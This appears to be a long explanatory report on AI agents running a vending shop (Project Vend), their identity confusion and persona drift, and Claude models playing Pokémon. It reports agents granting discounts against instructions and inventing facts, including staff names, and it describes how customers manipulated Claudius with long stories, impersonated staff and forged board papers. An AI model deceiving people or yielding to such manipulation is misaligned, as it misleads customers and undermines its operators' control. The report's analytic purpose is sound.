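Anthropic's explanation is that Claudius acted as a helpful assistant because it had been trained to be one. In an ordinary chat, the model should usually help the person making the request, but a shopkeeper works for an owner, who wants a higher price than the customer does. After the first phase, Anthropic speculated that the training had made Claudius far too willing to grant requests immediately. After the second, it wrote that the models had made decisions more like "a friend who just wants to be nice" than according to market principles.

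Experience with other companies' models supports this. Andon Labs had tried six models by August 2025 and found all its agents very eager to please. They gave discounts despite explicit instructions not to, and they invented things for customers' benefit. When Petersson asked an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b who made sure that prices were fair, it described a four-person pricing team. He asked for their names, and it supplied four, although it had noted in its reasoning that it had no names to give. The discounts and the inventions both gave customers something they wanted, either a favour or an answer.

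The explanation also fits what happened when Andon Labs gave Claudius a manager, Seymour. Backlund says Seymour was strict at first, but would agree to make an exception when Claudius told it about a customer in a difficult situation. Petersson hypothesizes that the models are still assistants "deep down", however hard the prompt pushes them to care about profit.

But helpfulness explains the Irn-Bru failure no better than greed does, since finding the drink would surely have pleased the customer and made the $85. It also doesn't explain why so many simple pleas failed. Long needed 140 messages, and The Cognitive Revolution quotes Backlund as saying that Claudius usually resisted tricks of one or two messages, but that a story built up over ten or more always worked.

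Conversation length probably matters because, after 100 messages with a determined reporter, much of what Claudius has to go on is the reporter's version of events and its own polite replies. The Decoder suggests that an overloaded context window may be why Claudius broke its own rules in the newsroom. This is compatible with Anthropic's view, since training could explain why Claudius's errors tend to favour the customer, and long conversations could explain why it eventually gives in. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs tested the two causes separately, for example by clearing the history before each new argument.

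### Could Claudius have known?

Another possible excuse is that Claudius had no way to check what people told it. A human shopkeeper can recognise a voice or walk over to the manager's desk, but Claudius relied on Slack messages, which in Andon Labs' early software carried only the sender's name. Customers created a profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee, which Claudius could not have detected by reasoning carefully about the message, and then convinced it to resell MacBooks for $5 each.

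Most of the other tricks were easier to check:

| Claim or proposal | How the agent could have checked | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius had already promised a discount | A record of its own quotes | Nothing, and the employee got $200 |
| An apparent Andon Labs employee wants MacBooks for $5 | Not from the profile, but a web search would show the usual price | The person who approved purchases |
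| The shop should fix a price for January onions | A web search for the law | Another employee |
| The shop should hire a guard at $10 an hour | A web search for the minimum wage | Another employee |
| The vote has made Mihir chief executive | A question to the project's overseers | The overseers |
| The board has suspended selling for profit | A question to the project's overseers | Nothing until the test ended |

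Claudius's first-phase instructions said it could ask Andon Labs questions for free, and it could search the web throughout. In all but a few of these failures, Claudius could have checked but did not.

The lack of customer records was a more serious handicap. If Claudius had not written down a price quote, it could not later tell a real promise from an invented one. Anthropic counted learning and memory among the main difficulties of the first phase and suggested software for tracking customers. Poor memory might also explain why the discount codes came back within days, because a decision to abolish them has no effect once it has dropped out of the agent's context. Eagerness to please would explain this too, and the published details are not enough to tell which was the cause.

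The customers were also unusually playful. Andon Labs reported several attempts a day to fool the agents at every site. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Petersson argued that Vending-Bench, with its cooperative simulated customers and suppliers, was probably a better guide to an ordinary vending machine than a machine in an AI company's kitchen was, as long as nobody told the public that an AI was running the ordinary machine. Backlund disagreed because he thought people would try to mess with any agent they could chat with.

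The number of attempts matters. If Claudius refused 99 out of 100 improper requests, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 140 times would still have a 76% chance of getting at least one yes. Long's messages built on one another, so the chance of success through persistence is probably higher than this calculation suggests. A single yes can also be very expensive, because every customer can use a discount code or a price of zero.

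Backlund's argument is stronger for any shop that takes requests by chat. The office and newsroom tests can't measure how often ordinary customers would try to cheat, but a real shop would also attract a few people who cheat for money, who would have more reason than a bored engineer to keep trying. Petersson's point holds for a machine that only sells what is on its shelves.

### Looking up the cost before naming a price

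The remedy with the best evidence behind it is a procedure for handling requests for new products. Anthropic required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting either. In the first phase, a customer might ask for a cube, and Claudius would quote a friendly price and learn the true cost only when it placed the order. Under the procedure, prices went up and waiting times got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic lists this among its most effective changes and concludes that it had "rediscovered that bureaucracy matters".

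With a procedure like this, the model doesn't have to judge whether a customer is honest, because every request goes through the same check. The procedure also gives the model a number to consider when it would otherwise see only a friendly message. But the evidence for it is a before-and-after comparison, and Anthropic had no second shop without the procedure to compare with. Anthropic also changed the models, tools and prompts in the same period, and its employees were losing interest in asking for deals.

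Checking costs doesn't help against a lie about who is in charge, either. The newsroom also tried the second-phase version of the shop, and forged board papers were enough to make everything free. An equivalent check on authority would require Claudius to confirm any change of management with a fixed contact before acting on it. Seymour, a second agent built on the same model, was a poor substitute because the story that convinced Claudius could also convince Seymour.

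The evidence for instructions and reminders is weaker. Anthropic says that better prompts reduced unwise discounts, but Andon Labs saw agents give discounts against their prompts. Andon Labs had more success reminding an agent of its profit goal during a conversation and asking whether its plan was feasible, as with the Happy Hour. These reminders came from Andon Labs staff or kind customers, so a shop that depends on them needs someone to watch the agent.

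Human approval of purchases stopped some losses. It prevented the sale of the $5 MacBooks, and it caught an email in which an agent tried to buy language-processing algorithms from MIT for a customer who falsely claimed to have a $1 million budget. But Backlund said that Andon Labs was very lenient and stepped in only for extreme orders, such as a ten-inch titanium cube for perhaps $6,000. A PlayStation 5 costs several times the $80 that Claudius could spend without approval in the newsroom, so a person let that order through unless someone had raised the limit. Some of the famous losses therefore reflect the organisers' wish to see what would happen. Approving purchases also does not protect goods already on the shelf.

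A checkout program that rejected any price below cost would have blocked both of the newsroom's giveaways, whatever Long wrote, because the model could not override it. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs describes trying this. The rule would stop Claudius from selling old stock at a loss, and it would not cover promises made outside the checkout, such as the one about the onions.

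## Identity confusion: the shopkeeper that said it wore a blazer

On 31 March and 1 April 2025, during the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius claimed to be human. Nobody seems to have talked it into this, and customers who tricked Claudius usually wanted free or cheap goods.

### From Sarah to the blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". The exchanges continued overnight, and Claudius claimed that it had visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons, in person to sign its first contract with Andon Labs.

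The next morning, Claudius announced that it would deliver products to customers in person. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's AI utterly fails at running a business* quotes it describing itself as "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie". Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff, but presumably none arrived, because its email tool could not send real emails.

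Claudius's notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic security that never took place. According to the notes, Claudius learned there that someone had modified it to believe it was a real person, as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave this explanation to baffled employees, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

Claudius's messages and notes are on record, and Anthropic and Andon Labs know who works for them and whether the meeting happened. Other parts of the story are inferred. Anthropic is interpreting the tone of Claudius's writing when it says that Claudius became irked when corrected, was later alarmed, and realised what day it was. The idea that the date helped Claudius recover is also an inference. It fits the order of events, but Anthropic says only that April Fool's Day "seemed" to offer a way out and that it isn't clear how Claudius recovered.

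### What counts as identity confusion

An agent shows identity confusion when it makes false statements about what it is, such as claiming a body or a human past. By this definition, the episode began with a more ordinary error, when the agent made up Sarah. Researchers call an invented fact about the world a hallucination, and the Venmo account the agent made up for customers' payments was another. The false account could have cost customers more than the blazer claim did, but it wasn't identity confusion, because a human shopkeeper can also give out a wrong account number. The identity confusion started when the agent claimed to have visited Evergreen Terrace, because only someone with a body can visit a house.

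Role-play on request is different because both sides know it is pretense. A customer can ask a model to talk like a pirate, and the model can stop when the customer asks a serious question. In Anthropic's account, nobody asked Claudius to play a human, and it didn't simply drop the claim when employees questioned it. The boundary is a little blurred because Anthropic had given Claudius a name and the role of a business owner, though that role didn't include wearing a blazer.

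The case also doesn't show whether Claude is conscious. The claim about the blazer was false whether or not Claudius had experiences, because it had no body. Its emails to security aren't conclusive either, since a model that has learned from many messages by frightened people can write one without being frightened. In its 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models, a report on their testing, Anthropic says it is unclear whether a model's expressions of emotion have any connection to experience.

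### Where the man in the blazer may have come from

Claudius's standing instructions described it much like a person, as the owner of a vending machine with a name, an email address and a "home office". In the text that Claude learned from, someone with a home office is nearly always human, and might well sign a contract in person. But the instructions also called Claudius "a digital agent" and said that humans at Andon Labs would do the physical work. Claudius worked under similar instructions for about a month, and Anthropic reports only one such episode. The prompt may explain what sort of person Claudius claimed to be, but not why this happened on 31 March.

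Anthropic also concedes that the set-up was "somewhat deceptive" in ways that Claudius discovered. For example, Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack. An agent that finds one false statement in its instructions has some reason to doubt the rest, including that it is a digital agent. This would fit Claudius's suspicion of Andon Labs and its appeal to security. But Anthropic doesn't say when Claudius noticed the discrepancy, and noticing it would give Claudius little reason to believe it had a body.

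The order of the claims suggests that each invention led to the next. A language model continues the text in front of it, and after the first message that text included Sarah. When the employee objected, Claudius could either withdraw her or defend its version. A long relationship with Andon Labs would support that version, such a relationship would include a contract, and someone must have signed it in person. Someone who could sign a contract in person could also deliver drinks. The Vending-Bench agent that reported its daily fee to the FBI built up its case in much the same way. The recovery also fits, because Claudius ended the episode by inventing a meeting. However, a similar explanation could be constructed afterwards for almost any sequence of messages, and this one doesn't explain why Claudius invented Sarah.

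Claudius invented Sarah on the afternoon of 31 March, so April Fools' Day does not explain how the episode began. At most, the date may have encouraged the claims that came overnight and the next morning. Anthropic says that no part of the episode was a joke.

These explanations are compatible. The most plausible combination is that an ordinary hallucination started a dispute, the dispute grew into a story, and the story's main character was the shop owner from the prompt. Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the confusion.

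### Does a long run wear down the assistant?

Another possible cause is a long history, which might gradually outweigh both a model's training as an assistant and its instructions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes the proposed cause, attention decay, in which the original instructions count for less as the conversation grows. As an illustration, 400 tokens of instructions make up 40% of a 1,000-token context but little more than 1% of a 30,000-token one, though models don't weigh text by its length alone.

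In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for this drift inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing. They then subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average for the model's ordinary behaviour, which gave a direction that measures how closely the model is keeping to its assistant role.

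Pushing the activations away from the assistant end produced behavior very like Claudius's. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model. After the push, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. When told to act as an economist, it said it had been born in São Paulo. This supports the idea that a job description can lead a model to claim a human past once it moves away from its usual role. But the researchers caused that shift themselves, and in models much smaller than Claude.

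To see when drift happens without such a push, the researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another AI model playing the user. The models mostly stayed in the assistant range when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical ones about AI. A model's position on the axis depended more on the latest user message than on its earlier position. The message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer.

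Ordering drinks is more like coding than philosophy, so this experiment gives little reason to expect that weeks of shopkeeping alone would pull Claudius out of its role. Arguing about whether Sarah exists, and then about whether Claudius can wear clothes, is more like the conversations that caused drift. The employees' corrections may even have made the confusion worse, although nobody has tested this on Claudius.

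Much longer sessions give a similar picture. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, collected 57 real work sessions with AI coding agents, some with thousands of steps. They copied a session at several points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. Another model scored the answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual cautious assistant. For each question, the drift was

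drift = score after meaningless filler − score after the real session,

where the filler had the same length. In tests on one long session, 17 of 23 models drifted by at least 0.30 points. A typical drifted answer named Python as a favourite when the model would normally have said that it had no preferences.

The drift was already there at the first checkpoint in each session and declined slightly afterwards, which is evidence against a gradual build-up. Summarising the history didn't reset it, and the average change across 169 summaries was −0.03 points. Most relevant to Claudius, answers to direct questions about identity stayed close to the top score. The models became more willing to have opinions but still said that they were AI systems. The size of the drift is uncertain, because scores from five judging models differed even on whether the average across all 57 sessions was above or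 below zero.

Newer models still vary greatly in how much they drift. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues measured a drift of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6. Lu and colleagues tried a remedy that resets a model's activations to a minimum value whenever they fall too far from the assistant end. This cut harmful replies to prompts that assign the model a dangerous character by nearly 60% without lowering its scores on ability tests. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents its model from a developer would not have.

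### Eternal transcendence

In Project Vend's second phase, Claudius and its chief executive, Seymour Cash, had a private Slack channel for discussing business, and Anthropic's staff sometimes woke up to find they had been chatting all night. After 12 hours and 47 minutes, Seymour announced "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and credited the business with $527 and an "infinite pipeline" across four continents. Claudius called this the pinnacle of achievement and promised an ultimate final response. In the Latent Space interview, Axel Backlund complained that the two were using up tokens and sending each other endless emojis.

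In a footnote, Anthropic links these chats to the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, a pattern it had described in the Claude 4 system card. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 could talk freely, 90% to 100% of conversations quickly turned to consciousness or the models' own existence. By 30 turns, most had moved on to cosmic unity, and the models often exchanged Sanskrit words, emojis or empty messages, including one conversation that contained the spiral emoji 2,725 times.

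The same system card reports that even in automated tests that gave Opus 4 a particular task or role, about 13% of interactions reached this state within 50 turns. Claudius and Seymour also had jobs to do, but at night they had little to respond to except each other. When Anthropic let the copies of Opus 4 end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before anything spiritual began. This suggests that being unable to leave contributed to the pattern. In the shop, Anthropic eventually stopped the night chats with more forceful prompts.

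Lukas Petersson guesses that hours of talk fill the context with the agents' own words and bring out the helpful assistants underneath. Lu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. In two of their three models, a strong push away from the assistant role produced mystical, poetic prose, and philosophical talk about AI also moved the models away from that role. Their evidence is better because they measured the direction of the shift, but they didn't test Claude. The pattern also depends on the model. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, which summarises later tests, consciousness was the main topic in about 72% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while copies of Opus 4.6 talked most often about whether they were merely performing.

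Neither Claudius nor Seymour claimed to be human in the messages that Anthropic published, so their night chats drifted in style and subject without showing identity confusion. The same is true of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Vending-Bench agent that wrote about itself as a character in a story. It first begged for something to do and offered to write a screenplay about a sentient vending machine. The story then described an agent "listlessly staring into the digital void". The tone was theatrical, but the character was an AI agent, as Gemini was. The date on an actual email brought the story back to reality, whereas Claudius returned to normal through a meeting that never happened.

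### The agent that thought Paul was someone else

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) shows how misleading a single incident can be. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, had been answering a series of "heartbeats", automatic messages that wake an agent so it can check whether there is anything to do. When its user then greeted it on the chat service Discord, it replied that it could not send messages on Discord and referred to Paul as someone else.

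Fraile Navarro tested the natural explanation, that these repetitive messages had gradually weakened Paul's identity, by replaying the situation. The replay included the recorded conversation word for word and kept the description of Paul in the instructions throughout. The failure occurred in none of 46 attempts.

The cause was a fault in the harness, which supplied the description of Paul when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed, although the conversation history was still there. The model failed in 37 of 40 sessions with this fault and in none of the 20 sessions where the harness supplied the description every time. One heartbeat caused failures as reliably as 15 did. When the model had just had a conversation with a person instead of heartbeats, and that conversation included many details about Paul, it kept the role in all 20 sessions even without the description.

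A return to normal conversation was also poor evidence of recovery. Some agents chatted normally after the user corrected them, but when Fraile Navarro asked 18 of them who they were, none identified itself as Paul. In sessions where the description had remained in place, 15 of 17 did.

Paul fell back to being Claude, the AI assistant, while Claudius moved towards a human identity, so Paul's case is not a direct model for Claudius. But Claudius also ran on a hastily built harness. Backlund says the first version reused almost all of Vending-Bench's code, and Petersson recalls that it took about three days. Nobody has reported a fault that would explain the blazer claim. Anthropic could look for the cause in the same way, by replaying the history from 31 March many times with one thing changed, such as the word "owner" or the false statement about email, but it describes no such test.

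### One episode in one month

The episode shows that an agent with an ordinary job can start claiming to be human without being asked to, and that correcting it may not stop it right away. The agent's own explanation of its behavior can also be wrong. Someone who read only Claudius's notes would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had played a prank on it.

We can infer very little from one episode about how often this happens. If such episodes occurred independently at a constant rate, one in a month would be compatible with anything from about one every three years to more than five a month. The true rate is probably towards the lower end, because Claudius got attention partly for behaving so strangely, and uneventful shops get less. Anthropic's report on the second phase, with newer models and more shops, describes no further claims to be human. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also an old model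 now, so even an exact rate for it would be a poor guide to the agents companies use today.

Anthropic worries that such behaviour could distress an agent's customers and co-workers, and that many agents built on similar models could go wrong for the same reason. Neither happened here. Claudius's customers were Anthropic employees, who knew at once that no one in a blazer would deliver their orders. A customer who did not know that an AI ran the shop could have waited a long time for the delivery.

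## Progress in the Pokémon runs, 2025 to 2026

Claude began playing Pokémon Red in public in February 2025 and first finished it in May 2026. Progress could mean getting further into the game, using fewer steps to reach the same place, or needing less help from the harness, and these did not always go together. Several models in 2025 were faster than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reach the places where it had got stuck, but got no further. Claude Opus 4.5 went well past those places, but had used about 230,000 steps by the time it was working on the last cave. Claude Fable 5 finished a Pokémon game with less help than any earlier Claude model, but Anthropic has not published how many steps it took.

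One reason for the disagreement is that the hardest obstacle largely determines how far a model gets. A model that doesn't recognise one kind of floor tile can get stuck at the first puzzle that uses it, however well it plays otherwise. A step count includes every small mistake, but it also depends on how many buttons the harness lets the model press at once. More help from the harness can hide either weakness. If a harness labelled the tile, for example, a weaker model could overtake a stronger one that had to identify it unaided.

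### The record, model by model

Anthropic published the first comparison, a chart of game milestones against actions taken, in its launch post for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the starting house, and the models between it and 3.7 Sonnet also got stuck very early. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges. Anthropic called it "super effective at trying multiple strategies and questioning previous assumptions", which doesn't fit well with its repeated deliberate defeats at Mt. Moon. Engadget reported that it did not finish the game in several runs during the stream's first month.

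Most of the later record comes from viewers who logged when Claude reached each place. Many of the entries rest on a single run.

| Model | Furthest point | Steps | Where it got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.0 Sonnet | The first house | – | The first house |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Three badges | About 35,000 | Before the fourth badge |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 | No further in the story than 3.7 Sonnet | Fewer than 3.7 Sonnet to the same places | The Rocket Hideout and Erika's gym |
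| Claude Opus 4.5 | Eight badges, Victory Road | About 230,000 | The boulder puzzles |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Victory Road | About 30,000 to get there | The boulder puzzles |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Finished Red, May 2026 | Not comparable | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | Finished FireRed, announced June 2026 | Not published | – |

Measured by distance alone, the four models after 3.7 Sonnet would show no improvement, though viewers saw them reach the same obstacles sooner. Distance also fails to show most of the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Both ended in Victory Road, but Opus 4.6 got there in less than a seventh of the steps. Opus 4.5 spent about 162,000 steps in two buildings. Even without those, it would have used about 68,000, more than twice as many as Opus 4.6 needed for the whole route.

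Opus 4.6 then spent months in Victory Road, and Opus 4.7 got through. It lost a close match to Blue, the final opponent, then bought items to heal and revive its Pokémon and won after a couple of attempts. People who had watched all the runs thought the win came from several modest improvements adding up, rather than from a dramatic increase in intelligence.

### What got better

The models improved most clearly at recognising objects. Early in the game, Professor Oak offers the player three Pokémon in balls on a table. Models from early 2025 struggled to tell where the balls were and sometimes took the wrong one. Opus 4.5 did this easily. It also recognised gyms, shops and Pokémon Centers as soon as they appeared, and could pick out Erika among the people in her gym.

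A reader of one viewer's account objected that nobody new to Pokémon could recognise Erika, so Opus 4.5 may have seen more pictures of the game in training. The viewer replied that earlier models also knew a great deal about the game but couldn't use that knowledge because they misread the screen. The reply is fair but doesn't rule out the objection, because a model can become better at seeing in general and more familiar with Pokémon at the same time.

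Note-taking improved too. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares the files two models had written after 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only reached the second town but had 31 files, including two almost identical notes on caterpillar-like Pokémon. It mostly copied down what characters said. Opus 4.6 had won three badges and had ten files sorted into folders. One file held lessons from its own failures, such as which move to use quickly against an opponent that puts its team to sleep. For mazes with tiles that spin the player, it noted that different entrances lead to different places and that it should try them all.

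Anthropic chose these examples, and one model is much older than the other. BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web, gives better evidence that the model itself improved. In this test, Anthropic let models summarise their own history when it grew too long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of how much room it had for this. With the same set-up, Opus 4.5 scored 68% and Opus 4.6 scored 84%. Better search may account for some of the gain, but the results fit what viewers saw on the stream, where Opus 4.5 could follow old notes that 3.7 Sonnet would have ignored.

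Claude's improvement at noticing failure is much harder to judge. Viewers thought Opus 4.5 and its successors changed their approach sooner, but they were less sure whether Opus 4.7 was better at this than Opus 4.6. The best available data are logs of when each model entered and left each dungeon. Opus 4.7 switched between dungeons much more often than earlier models. This shows that it was more willing to leave, though leaving did not always help, as in Rock Tunnel.

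Claude's planning also improved, but it remained short-sighted. In the Safari Zone, Opus 4.5 picked up Surf, a move for crossing water, but left behind the gold teeth, which the player must trade for Strength, a move for pushing boulders. Much later, it realized it had to go back, and it used its notes to find the spot quickly. Opus 4.5 also treated fights with other trainers as more or less random, whereas Opus 4.7 understood that trainers attack anyone who walks into their line of sight, and it could walk around them. Yet in one boulder puzzle, Opus 4.7 took almost a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left, even though it had both a note and a screenshot of a switch on that side.

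### More tools and less advice

David Hershey changed the harness often between these runs, sometimes giving the model more help and sometimes less. For Opus 4.7, he added a tool that enlarges part of the screen and another that saves screenshots for later. He presumably added the zoom tool because of the switches in Victory Road, but Opus 4.7 could see those without it.

The saved screenshots were occasionally useful. In Cerulean City, Opus 4.7 passed a building labelled "Poké" and mistook it for a shop because of its blue roof. Shops have blue roofs in later Pokémon games, and every Claude model has made this mistake at first. Opus 4.7 then saw a building labelled "Mart", looked back at its screenshot, and concluded that the first building was probably the Pokémon Center.

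By the time of Opus 4.7, Hershey had also removed several things from the harness: the critic, the hints that helped Claude interpret the picture, much of the prompt's general advice, and some limits on memory files and button presses. It isn't obvious whether removing a limit counts as giving the model more help or less. A limit of a few presses stops a weak model from walking ten squares in the wrong direction before it sees the next screenshot, but it only adds steps for a model that can plan ten moves correctly.

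Step counts for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are not comparable because of the change to button presses. Opus 4.7 could put longer sequences into one step and press A several times in a row to get through dialogue and menus. Escaping from wild Pokémon therefore took fewer steps, which left more of its context window for the puzzles. One viewer suspected that Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, but nobody seems to have published a count.

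Running the older models in the newer harness would be the obvious check, and viewers asked for it, but a complete run takes too long and costs too much. Without that comparison, Claude's finishing the game is better evidence of progress than the number of steps it took. None of the added tools solves a boulder puzzle, and Opus 4.7 won without the critic that had helped 3.7 Sonnet get out of Mt. Moon.

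### FireRed from screenshots alone

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, with a "minimal, vision-only harness". The model saw only screenshots, with no map, navigation tool or data from the game's memory. Anthropic said earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with extra tools. If so, Fable 5 got further with less help, so extra tools don't explain the improvement. Anthropic published a time-lapse video but not the harness code, the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts.

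The hobbyist Qingze Hu tried to reproduce Anthropic's vision-only Pokémon run with a harness of about 800 lines of code, described in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026). At each step, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 steps, the harness replaced the history with a summary written by the model. The game was a Chinese fan translation of FireRed, because that was the copy Hu had.

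Fable 5 chose its first Pokémon by step 72 and delivered a parcel to Professor Oak by step 278. It took about 1,100 more steps to get through the next forest to Pewter City, and won the first badge at step 1,785, after $65.40 in fees. On the way, it worked out that the player can jump down a ledge but not climb it, recorded this in its notes, and had no further trouble with ledges. When the run ended at step 2,000, it was on Route 3, the road to Mt. Moon.

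This is good evidence that Fable 5 can play FireRed from screenshots, but Hu made one attempt and stopped after one of eight badges. Hu estimates that a complete run would take tens of thousands of steps and cost a low four-figure sum, but the figures behind this estimate give a wide range. The 2,000 steps advanced the game's clock by about 19 minutes, and a person needs about 25 hours to finish, so scaling by the clock gives about 158,000 steps and $5,800. Hu's later estimate that the run covered about 10% of the main story gives 20,000 steps and $735. Neither calculation allows for a place like Silph Co., where Opus 4.5 spent more than 50,000 steps.

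Hu also says that the game ran in real time, without pausing while the model was thinking, which would make the test harder than Anthropic's description requires. That is hard to reconcile with the game clock, which showed 19 minutes after a session of almost seven hours. Hu also told the model in the prompt that the game advances only when the model acts. Pokémon battles wait for the player, so this probably made little difference to the result.

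In August, Hu gave Fable 5 another official game, and it won the first badge at about step 1,110. In *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, Hu attributes the faster result mainly to two changes in the harness. The prompt no longer specified what the model should put in its notes, and the tool description no longer recommended short button sequences. With these changes, Fable 5 wrote itself longer instructions, including battle plans and a small town map, and pressed an average of 4.26 buttons per step instead of 3.34.

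Step counts can mislead because the number of button presses per step varies. If the averages held up to the first badge, Fable 5 pressed about 5,960 buttons in FireRed and 4,730 in Sapphire. Steps fell by 38% but presses by only about 21%, so nearly half of the apparent gain came from more presses per step. The two games also have different maps, and Hu ran each once.

*SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori et al., 2026) avoids this problem by counting the frames the game displays, about 60 per second. A sequence of ten presses takes the same number of frames whether the model sends it in one step or ten. In the paper's October 2026 test, Claude Opus 5 won the first badge in Pokémon Blue after 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes of game time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 frames and xAI's Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames, or 11 minutes. Like Hu's runs, this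 test ends at the first badge. It appears to be the newest published test of a Claude model on Pokémon, and Anthropic does not seem to have announced another complete playthrough since Fable 5's.

### What the model already knew

Hu first took the FireRed run as a simple confirmation of Anthropic's claim, but then read the model's written reasoning. At step 78, just after picking its first Pokémon, Fable 5 wrote a plan in its notes to beat its rival, walk north to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" from the shop and take it back to the professor. The game had not yet shown Fable 5 any of this, and did not mention the parcel until step 219, so the plan can only have come from training.

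Fable 5 had instructions in its prompt not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. It still referred to Viridian by its English name 304 times, although the screen showed only the Chinese one. On Route 3 it recognised an opponent from his opening line and tried to recall his team. Hu points out that a model can't switch off such knowledge, because even recognising a dialogue box depends on training. Hu concludes that Fable 5 took its route from memory and used the screen to carry it out. In Sapphire, Fable 5 also planned several errands ahead, though it believed throughout that it was playing the companion game, Ruby.

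Hu tested the idea on Pokémon Crystal, an older official game, and Fable 5 never got past Route 29, near the start. Hu thinks the model remembered Crystal less precisely than FireRed. That may be true, but the test is weak evidence for it. The run lasted 763 steps and restarted from the beginning several times, and the model identified where it had to go but couldn't find the way through.

*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also gives a reason to doubt Hu's explanation. Frontier models answered questions about how to progress through Crystal almost perfectly. They did just as well on Red, but scored below 30% on two fan-made games, Pokémon Brown and Pokémon Prism. The researchers then built an agent on Gemini 3.6 Flash and had it play. In Red, it first aimed to trigger the scene with Professor Oak by trying to leave the town. Within 100 steps, it had a Pokémon, had beaten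 its rival and had reached the next town, though it eventually got stuck trying to pick a second starting Pokémon. In Brown, it spent its first 100 steps in the starting town, talking to people in their houses, and never walked south to the town where a professor hands out Pokémon. The pattern was similar in Crystal and Prism.

This comparison is more convincing than Hu's Crystal run because the same agent played all four games. But Ashok and colleagues go too far in concluding that frontier models cannot play through such games without human-built aids. Most of the models that played were small and cheap, and Fable 5 finished FireRed from screenshots.

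Hu's test of Fable 5 on an unfamiliar game also shows a large gap. In *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a fan-made game from January 2026, the player works for the villains, and the model is very unlikely to have read a guide to it. *The Brave Wanderer* compares 2,000 steps of this game with the 2,000 steps of FireRed:

| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | One badge, then part of Route 3 | Part of the first mission |
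| Time a person would need for this | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Text written by the model | 513,000 tokens | 921,000 tokens |
| Times it wrote that it was "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated conversations | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated screens | 8% | 11% |

Hu estimates that Fable 5 completed about 10% of FireRed's main story but only 1% of the fan-made game. These percentages exaggerate the difference because the fan-made game is much longer. The gap is about threefold when measured by the time a person would need. The fan-made game also starts in a warehouse maze that is harder than FireRed's opening, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the whole gap, as Hu acknowledges. A cleaner test would rearrange FireRed's own map, so that the model's knowledge of the original would mislead it.

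Even so, Fable 5 learned the menus and the fights, and after losing to another recruit, it wrote a plan for the rematch and won. Its worst failure was in navigation. At step 456, it stood in front of a Pokémon Center and walked past it. More than 1,000 steps later, a character sent it to someone inside that building, but it hadn't found its way back by the end of the run.

Fujinuma and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving models a complete list of button presses that reached the first gym and asking them to make it faster. In Pokémon, no model improved the list by more than 1%. In Tuxemon, a similar but much less famous game, two models improved it by about 6% to 7%, but four of the ten never submitted a list that reached the gym. A model's rank in one game did not predict its rank in the other (rank correlation −0.18). The researchers say this is consistent with models having memorised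 the popular game. But ten models is a small sample, and because the Pokémon results all lie within 1% of one another, their order may be mostly chance.

Models have memorised guides to Red and FireRed, so their results in these games overstate how well they would play an unfamiliar one. Memorisation is a weaker explanation for the improvement from one Claude model to the next, because 3.7 Sonnet was also trained on text about the game. Better recall helped in places. Early Claude models could not find the way out of Cerulean City, past a small tree on the east side, and later ones recalled it. But models showed little sign of recalling how to solve the puzzles that ended runs, such as the boulders in Victory Road.

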